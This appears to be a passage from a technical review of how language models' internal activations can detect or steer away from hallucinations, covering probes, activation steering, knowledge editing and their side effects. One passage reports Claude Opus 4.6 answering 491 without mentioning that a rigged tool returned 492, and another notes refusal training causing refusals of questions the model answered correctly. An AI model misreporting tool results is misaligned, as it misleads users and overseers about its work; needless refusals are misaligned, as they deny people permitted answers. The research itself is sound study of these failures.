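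Some of this similarity follows from their definition, which selects errors that depend heavily on the name, as right answers do. But they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last word, and this affected associated errors and right answers in much the same way. This independent test supports their conclusion.

Associated errors made up 16% of errors overall but about 29% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, so they matter more in practice than the overall figure suggests. Refusal training is also less effective against them. When the researchers trained the model to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

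Simhi and colleagues showed that small changes to a prompt can make a model give wrong answers about facts it knows, and later found that the model can be highly confident in these errors. Such errors overlap with associated errors but are not the same. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the model could have named Obama's birthplace under a different prompt.

Other researchers have changed such signals to test whether a model uses them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing the activations along these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the name to the end of the question, where the answer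 begins. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the pretrained version of the model, so chat training seems to have used an existing mechanism.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related circuit in one of the company's Claude models. A default pathway leads the model to reply that it can't answer, and features that respond to familiar names switch this pathway off. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, these features still switch the pathway off, and the model makes something up. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that both teams found that these features causally affect whether the model attempts an answer.

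This mechanism would explain why a model may decline a question about an unknown person but invent details about a slightly better-known one. It also implies that measuring familiarity won't catch the error about Obama, since his name is very familiar to the model. Familiarity may affect refusals only indirectly. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that the direction for recognizing a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing.

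A model's activations can show whether a question is about something real or invented before the model starts to answer. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama 3 8B about real and invented items in eight categories, such as proteins, airports and legal matters. One question was about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented condition. A classifier trained on seven categories could distinguish real from invented items in the eighth with 92.5% to 100% accuracy, using the activations just before the first word of the reply.

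The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on its training questions. A classifier trained only on the medical questions performed close to chance on all the other categories. So did one trained on questions that don't require knowledge about the name, such as which letter "Marie Curie" ends with. This suggests that the classifier detects the model's reaction to a request for facts about an unknown name, and not just the unfamiliar name. Ardoin and colleagues also found that adding the direction to the activations changed how often the model made things up.

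### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is better, but the reward does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

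They used the method on a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. The user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude replied 491 without mentioning the conflict. The arithmetic was right, but the reply misrepresented the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that number. References to deception appeared only at the answer, so the researchers doubt that Claude had planned to deceive. They also traced the influence of individual features with a separate method and again found that the earlier 491 had outweighed the tool's 492.

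The descriptions also contain hallucinations. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighboring words were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means. The method is therefore better suited to investigating one puzzling error than to checking every answer.

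### Flagging invented details in long answers

Real answers often contain dozens of names, dates and references, and only some may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag the invented ones as the model writes them. Their dataset, LongFact++, expands an earlier set of 2,280 prompts, LongFact, by adding about ten times as many new ones. It includes questions about specialized topics, famous people and court cases, and requests for citations.

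Models answered these prompts at length, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or reference in the answers. If it found no support, it labeled the item as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling system caught 81% of the errors but flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Labeling mistakes affect both training and the measured results.

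The simpler version of the probe uses a weighted sum of activations near the end of the network to estimate the probability that each token is part of a fabricated phrase. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training increasingly focuses on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The aim is for at least one token to score high in a wrong phrase and for all tokens to score low in a correct one. The stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small add-on weights, throughout most of the model.

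The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word-piece. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly.

| | Long answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers | Trivia | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
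| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The medical and math questions were not in the training data, yet the probes generalized to them better than in most of the experiments above. The variety of the training data probably helped. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers, whereas those trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia.

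An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. The stronger probe catches 72% of the invented items in long answers when it is set to flag 10% of the genuine ones. If an answer contains 100 items and 20 are invented, the probe flags about 14 invented items and 8 genuine ones, so almost two in three warnings are correct. If a better model invents only two of the 100, the probe flags one or two invented items and about ten genuine ones, so only about one warning in eight is correct. As models become more accurate, a probe therefore has to improve to keep the same share of its warnings correct.

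The probes are also poorly suited to detecting false connections between real things, such as the claim that Greta Gerwig was nominated for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*. The person, the award and the film all exist. The labeling system sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes may catch some of them, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the probes for this.

### Using a reading without steering the model

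A developer can act on a warning without changing how the model works. The simplest option is to highlight doubtful details for the user to check. Another is to stop the answer and say "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, where the model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got less than 30% of those right. Stopping whenever the probe's score exceeded a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the right answers. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

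A false alarm does much less harm if it triggers a web search instead of a refusal, since the user may still get the right answer. The developer can then set a low threshold and catch more errors. By taking the reading before the model starts its answer, the developer can send the question to search before the model writes anything false, but an early reading is usually less accurate. For Mistral's trivia answers, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, compared with 0.85 once the model had written the key word.

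Users of closed models have no access to the activations, but they could run the answers through a second, open model and probe its activations instead. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to another model's text. Probes worked better when the model processing the text was larger. They all did worse on text written by larger models, probably because a small model can't be used to confirm facts it hasn't learned. The method may therefore work poorly when the closed model is much stronger than the open one.

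None of this helps much with associated errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because the model's internal activity is so similar to when it answers correctly. Cheang and colleagues recommend combining internal readings with retrieval or fact-checking. To catch these errors, the system would have to check some answers even when the probe gives no warning, particularly answers about well-known subjects.

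## Does steering a model's activations make its answers more accurate?

A developer can change a model's activations while it writes, instead of using them to flag an error. Activation steering does this by adding a vector *v*, scaled by a strength α, to the activations *h* (*h′ = h + αv*). The developer has to choose the vector, its strength, and where in the model to add it. The vector is usually the mean difference in activations between examples of one behavior and examples of its opposite.

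Researchers often choose which layer to steer by trying many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that steering Llama 2 7B worked best around layer 13 of 32. A vector taken from that layer also worked at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the relevant information by then. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while some researchers change only the newest position.

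Researchers also choose the steering strength, α, by trial and error. A weak push has little effect, while a strong one moves the activations outside the range that later layers normally handle, and the text becomes incoherent. Values of α from different papers are not comparable because researchers scale their vectors differently.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to correct answers that a model gets wrong even though its activations contain information about the right one. They steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 of these, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. The method has four steps:

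1. Pair the 817 TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labeled pairs. Have the model read each pair, and record the activations of every head at the last position.
2. Train a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs, and test it on the rest. For many heads the probe did no better than guessing, but the best one was right 83.3% of the time.
3. Select the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, find the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
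4. As the model writes, shift each selected head along its direction:

*new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ*

Here θ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Li and colleagues set α to 15, so if σ were 0.1, they would move the head's activation by 1.5. The shift is the same for every question, so a developer can build it permanently into the model, adding almost no computation when the model runs.

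The table shows their results for LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA. Each method used 5% of the questions as training data or examples. The combined score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| | Truthful (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Steering | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
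| Examples and steering | 53.5 | 51.4 |

Steering made the model considerably more truthful, but putting example answers in the prompt worked better. Adding steering to the examples gained another two points.

Steering had a larger effect on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain point the combined score fell.

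The choice of direction also affected the results. In a separate comparison, LLaMA had a combined score of 42.3% when steered along the mean difference, 34.8% along the direction the probes had learned, and 31.2% along a random direction. The direction that best separates true from false answers was therefore not the best one for steering.

Li and colleagues applied the same shift to other question sets. They checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the steered model was barely better than chance on the Google questions. Tian and colleagues found that the method improved biographies far less than preference fine-tuning did.

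### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering on hallucination more directly. They had GPT-4 write questions with two possible answers, one factual and one hallucinated. The model read each question twice, once followed by the letter of the hallucinated answer and once by the letter of the factual one. The steering vector is

*v = average of (activation at the hallucinated letter − activation at the factual letter)*

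The two texts in each pair differ by only one letter, so most unrelated features, such as the topic, cancel out. Adding *v* should produce more hallucinations, and subtracting it should produce fewer.

On 50 new questions, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the hallucinated answer from 54% to 42%. An instruction in the prompt lowered it only to 47%, and using both gave the same 42% as steering alone.

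Subtracting the vector also lowered GPT-4's rating of how much Llama 2 7B hallucinated in open-ended answers, from 3.28 to 2.60 on a scale up to 10. Fine-tuning the model to pick the letter of the factual answer raised the rating to 3.96, although the researchers had not optimized the training settings. The ratings measure how strongly an answer shows hallucination, not how many of its facts are right.

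The same intervention made the model worse at answering factual questions. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with each question reduced to two options. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, though Panickssery and colleagues consider the effects on MMLU small. Subtracting the vectors for five of the six other behaviors also lowered the score, so the drop isn't specific to the hallucination vector.

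### Adjusting the push to the text

A fixed push may be too strong for one text and too weak for another. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore measure how far the activation already lies along the mean difference and set a target for it at each layer. They then add

*push = (target − current value) × Kv*

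If the target is 10 and the current value is 4, the push is proportional to 6, and it falls to zero when the value reaches 10. The matrix *K* accounts for how later layers will transform the change. To calculate it, the researchers approximate each layer by a linear function and apply the linear quadratic regulator, an engineering method from 1960. The regulator finds the pushes that minimize a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the pushes. The researchers calculate *K* once, before the model is in use, so steering adds little work while the model writes.

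The table shows results for the models before and after this kind of steering and, for comparison, for inference-time intervention. The first two result columns give the combined score on TruthfulQA.

| | Before → after (%) | Inference-time intervention (%) | MMLU accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 → 67.8 | 47.5 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 → 63.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
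| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2 → 76.3 | 57.0 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3 → 84.7 | 53.2 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Llama's score rose by 17 percentage points, a 38% increase over its original score, with no loss on MMLU. The older method raised Llama's score much less and slightly lowered the scores of two other models.

The two Qwen models gained most on TruthfulQA, where they repeated fewer myths, but they got about seven more exam questions wrong out of every 100 on MMLU. Whether they are more accurate overall depends on what people ask them. Skifstad and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of steering, so their results don't show whether a good prompt would have worked as well.

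### Why the gains may not extend to missing facts

TruthfulQA is unusually well suited to steering because the right answer to its questions is often that nothing special happens, as with the question of what happens if you smash a mirror. The training text probably contains both the myth and the correction, so steering the model towards general skepticism could improve many answers at once.

Steering that shifts a model's activations in the same direction for every question can't supply a birthday the model never learned, because that one direction can't contain a different date for each person.

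The evidence on obscure facts is consistent with this. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three small models and tested them on questions from Wikipedia. Steering had little effect on hallucination in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but two of the methods improved Llama 3.1 8B's score by 50%. The score is the share of prompts on which the model did not hallucinate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from more correct answers.

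### Steering or simply asking?

Unlike activation steering, prompting also works for users of closed models. *AxBench* (2025) compares the two on a different task, which is to make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it responds to an ordinary request. There are 500 concepts. A language-model judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

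*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)*

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0, so a nonsensical response gets 0 even if it mentions the bridge. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with mean differences did much worse, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders did worse still.

Newer steering methods score higher than prompting on this measure, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) that these methods cause more side effects. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The table shows some of their results for the 2B model, as changes on the same scale from 0 to 2.

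| | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with small add-on weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained steering (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The mean difference had about a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. Answers steered with A-PSR, which learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each position, expressed the concept most clearly but often strayed from the request. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, including tests of knowledge, math and truthfulness. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did without also causing more side effects.

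These studies measure whether a model mentions something, which is much easier to steer than whether it is right. Few studies directly compare steering with prompting on truthfulness, and their results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that giving the model example answers worked better than steering, but Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked better than an instruction. Both tests used models from 2023, and newer models probably follow instructions better. Simhi and colleagues showed that adding a single line to the prompt can correct many errors about facts the model knows.

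### How steering can add errors

Steering a model towards something other than accuracy can make its answers less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a plain request, such as "be funny", into changes to sparse autoencoder features. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behavior, finds the features that distinguish them, and calculates new values for those features.

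The researchers wrote 14 such requests, including ones for a professional, empathetic or concise style. They combined each with 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had two Llama models reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the request and how coherent it was, both on scales up to 5.

| | Style, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B (%) | Style, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B (%) |
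|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed the style somewhat more than the prompt did, but the smaller model got about 20 more questions wrong out of 100. When the researchers steered it to be educational and accessible, its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Some of the lost accuracy came from broken text rather than incorrect answers, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. None of the 14 requests was for accuracy, so steering with a feature related to truth might lower accuracy less.

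Strong steering can also make a model invent facts that aren't in the document it is summarizing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion weights, while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as topic, sentiment or reading level, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

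Moderate steering changed most of these properties as intended. At strengths above 2, the models began to make up details that suited the vector. When steered toward positive sentiment, for example, they added happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they kept repeating a few related words. Steering for sentiment led to more invented details than steering for reading level. This makes sense because the simplest way to make a sad story more cheerful is to change what happened in it. Braun and colleagues found these inventions by reading examples and did not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

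Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in small models but about the same control in large ones. The best compromise was to combine a prompt with moderate steering. For Gemma 3 12B, a prompt combined with steering at a strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. But above a strength of about 1, the combination could damage the summaries more than steering alone did.

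### Side effects of steering against hallucination

An intervention aimed at hallucination can change behavior that has nothing to do with accuracy. Siu and colleagues steered each model against one kind of unwanted output at a time and measured the changes in everything else. Their summary measure is

*entanglement = √(average squared change across the other tests)*

In one test, the model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. When the researchers steered against answers that contradict a supplied document, Gemma chose the left-leaning statement more often and Llama chose it less often. They don't know why. One possibility is that the examples used to build the steering vector differ in more than accuracy, and each model represents those other differences in its own way.

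The changes were largest when the researchers did not screen out vectors that strongly affected responses to ordinary prompts. With this screening, scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, but in Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average. Even methods with the same aim had different side effects. When the researchers steered Llama against errors on the Wikipedia questions, one method also made it contradict supplied documents less often, while contrastive activation addition made it do so more often. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when it is used for an unrelated purpose.

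Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for side effects on behaviors closer to the one being steered. They steered models to follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 US college basketball championship, but the researchers supplied a text altered to name Duke and tried to steer the model to answer "Duke" when asked who won.

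They then checked two cases in which the model should still answer "Arkansas", one with no text and one with irrelevant text on a related subject, such as a sentence about who won in 1996. The table gives the percentage of intended answers before and after steering with a mean difference, calculated from the changes they report.

| | Altered text | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
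| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering made all four models follow the altered text more often and mostly preserved their answers to questions asked without a text. When the text was irrelevant, however, three of the models answered almost no questions correctly, down from 14% to 25% before steering. The other four steering methods had similar effects. The researchers had included questions without a text in the training examples to protect the model's own knowledge, but this did not prevent the drop in accuracy with irrelevant texts.

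The test may exaggerate the harm, because only the reference answer counts as correct. A reply that the 1994 winner isn't named in the text would be marked wrong, although many users would prefer it. Still, Goyal and Daumé interpret the drop as a sign that the steered models rely too readily on whatever text they are given. That would be a serious problem in a system that retrieves documents, since search results often include passages about the wrong year or person.

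### Can better steering avoid these costs?

Developers can reduce side effects by steering only when necessary. Braun and colleagues did not steer when the activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This preserved more of the text's quality but gave them less control over it.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when the activations suggest that the prompt is of the relevant kind. This generally reduced hallucination more than steering every prompt did, with only slightly more side effects than their standard method. With one steering method, it reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% on questions with conflicting documents. But steering Llama against contradictions this way still made it more biased and worse at moral judgments.

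Others argue that sparse autoencoders perform poorly because the wrong features are chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to choose and name the features, and their method performed nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning on *AxBench*. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that feature labels can be misleading. It also makes the method less distinctive, because the developer needs labeled examples of the target, much as they would to compute a mean difference or fine-tune the model.

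Training the steering vector also helps. Yang and colleagues found that trained methods generally balanced control and side effects better than methods that only compare average activations. But trained methods tend to need more data. With only a few examples, the mean-difference method, which compares averages, kept a relatively large share of its full effect, while A-PSR, a trained method, lost much of its advantage.

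A developer might also steer individual neurons, which would avoid training a sparse autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation can take as few active neurons as active autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace how a model produces its output, which could help developers find what to change. Neither their result nor Jørgensen and Hansen's shows whether changing those neurons would make answers more accurate.

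## Why can an error be visible inside a model and still not be correctable?

In 2023, researchers could locate facts in a model and change them, but knowing where a fact was stored largely failed to help them choose where to make the change. Studies from 2026 find a similar gap between detection and correction for false outputs. A simple probe can detect almost perfectly whether a question is about something invented, or whether a patient is in danger, but acting on its results corrects only some of the errors.

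### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they ran the noisy prompt again and restored one of the original activations at a time:

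*tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" with the activation restored − probability without it*

A large effect means the activation carries much of the information that leads to the answer. The effect was largest in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, apart from the last layers just before the answer. In those middle layers, it came mainly from the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time.

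The editing method ROME treats part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The key is a vector *k* that represents the Space Needle, and multiplying it by the weights *W* gives the value, which represents the information stored in the model about it. ROME finds a new value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. It then changes *W* so that *Wk = v*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

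ROME worked well, so tracing seemed to have found the right place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and editing each fact at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

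One reason tracing explains little of the variation in editing success is that ROME works at almost any layer. At every layer tested except the last, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the largest possible effect, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream. An editor could then change a fact at layer 6 even if the model stores it in layers 16 to 20.

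Tracing still helps find the right general area. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing and direct tests of editing both pointed to the early and middle layers at the end of the subject's name. But the result for a single fact can depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL with different wordings.

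An edited fact can differ from a learned one. GPT-2 XL normally completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" becomes the leading candidate at layer 42. After an edit that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the leading candidate at layer 24. Another edit, which placed China in Antarctica, made the model about 50 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Editing requires someone to know the right answer already, so it suits known errors better than unexpected ones.

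Successful steering is equally weak evidence of where a behavior is located in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads whose probes best separate true from false answers. With the original method, steering 16 of these heads in Alpaca 7B worked much better than steering 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible change for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the result of training the whole model. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were as effective as training the whole model, even though none of the five had an accurate probe.

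### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

A probe has to separate two classes, so it should give little weight to activation entries that vary a lot within each class. But if the class averages differ in those entries, a steering vector needs them to move an activation from one class to the other.

If the activations in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, the best possible detector is

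*w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ*

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that shows how much each entry varies within a class and which entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance.

Suppose activations have only two entries, false answers average (0, 0) and true answers average (2, 0.5). Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.04, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. The detector is then

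*w = (2/4, 0.5/0.04) = (0.5, 12.5)*

The probe relies almost entirely on the second entry, where the classes differ by 2.5 standard deviations, and almost ignores the first, where they differ by only one standard deviation. This makes it an excellent probe, but it points about 74° away from the mean difference. The table shows the effect of moving the average false answer along each direction by 2.06, the distance between the two averages.

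| | AUROC as a probe | Position after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.97 | (0.08, 2.06) |
| Mean difference | 0.77 | (2, 0.5) |

Pushing along the mean difference reaches the average true answer exactly. Pushing along the probe's direction covers only 4% of the distance in the first entry and goes four times too far in the second. The second push ends almost eight standard deviations from the average true answer, so the result is unlike anything the later layers normally process. Yet the probe would score it as more clearly true than almost any real true answer, which makes a probe's score a poor test of steering along its own direction.

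The push's effect on the output depends on how later layers use the activations. If they used only the second entry, the detector would work well for steering. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) objects more generally that adding a probe to the activations mixes two kinds of mathematical object, because a probe is a rule for turning activations into a score. It proposes "dual steering", which adds the probe in a space where the addition is valid and is designed to disturb other behavior as little as possible.

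### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a whole range of directions:

*w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ*

The term λ*I* adds the same number, λ, to every variance. As λ grows, the direction depends less on the variances and turns towards the mean difference. In the example with two entries, setting λ to the average variance, 2.02, reduces the angle between them from 74° to 22°.

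A direction can seem to steer well simply because it disrupts the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions after neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

The experiments tested truthfulness with answers from TruthfulQA and sentiment with Yelp reviews. The best probes had a λ close to the average variance and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was between 10 and about 300 times the average variance, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. In a repeat of the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. These combinations are not independent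 tests, because they involve only three models and two concepts.

Steering truthfulness with the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For both concepts, directions at the probing end of the range pointed about 63° to 76° away from the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to differences between the texts they used for probing and steering. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the true answer's probability relative to that of the best false answer, and this can change without changing the answer a model gives.

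They also translated directions from one model to another. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes, while the translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a truth direction that transfers well as a probe, as in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, may transfer less well for steering.

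### Invented names in Gemma 2-2B

The mean difference can also fail. Galeone and colleagues computed the mean difference between 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The length of a name's input vector separated them with 83% accuracy before the model had processed anything, so part of the signal comes from the names themselves. But a single attention head also distinguished obscure real things from well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model seems to detect familiarity and not just odd spelling.

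The researchers then tried to use such signals to stop the model from making up answers:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the mean difference between invented and real questions | Fewer refusals |
| Amplify an autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names up to 50 times | No change in refusals; two right answers lost |
| Switch off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups | No change |
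| Add a detecting direction built from cautious words | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |

The last direction comes from the model's output vocabulary. It is the average vector for openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for openings such as "The", and it also separates invented names from real ones.

Galeone and colleagues think that the mean difference captured differences between the questions rather than what causes refusals. This is plausible because the model usually answered both kinds of questions, so comparing them would not isolate what makes it refuse. They also found that the detecting signal has little influence on the output. Near the end of the network, the probability that the model would start by repeating "Nor" from "Norlandia" was about 99%, and removing the detecting direction from the activations hardly changed this.

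A refusal direction built from words such as "No" and "cannot" was about 83° from the detecting direction built from cautious words, and about 93° from the mean-difference direction. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions would be close to 90° apart.

The angle between the two word-based directions was between 78° and 83° in all four models tested. The angles may be similar partly because the word lists share "I", "It" and "The". If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give an angle of about 84°. The result for the mean difference is more informative because its detecting direction doesn't depend on a choice of words.

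To bring detection and control closer together, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detecting direction 15° towards refusal:

*new direction = 0.97 × detecting direction + 0.26 × refusal direction*

The second term uses only the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the detection direction. The refusal rate rose from 40% to 73% on 30 new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The steered model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

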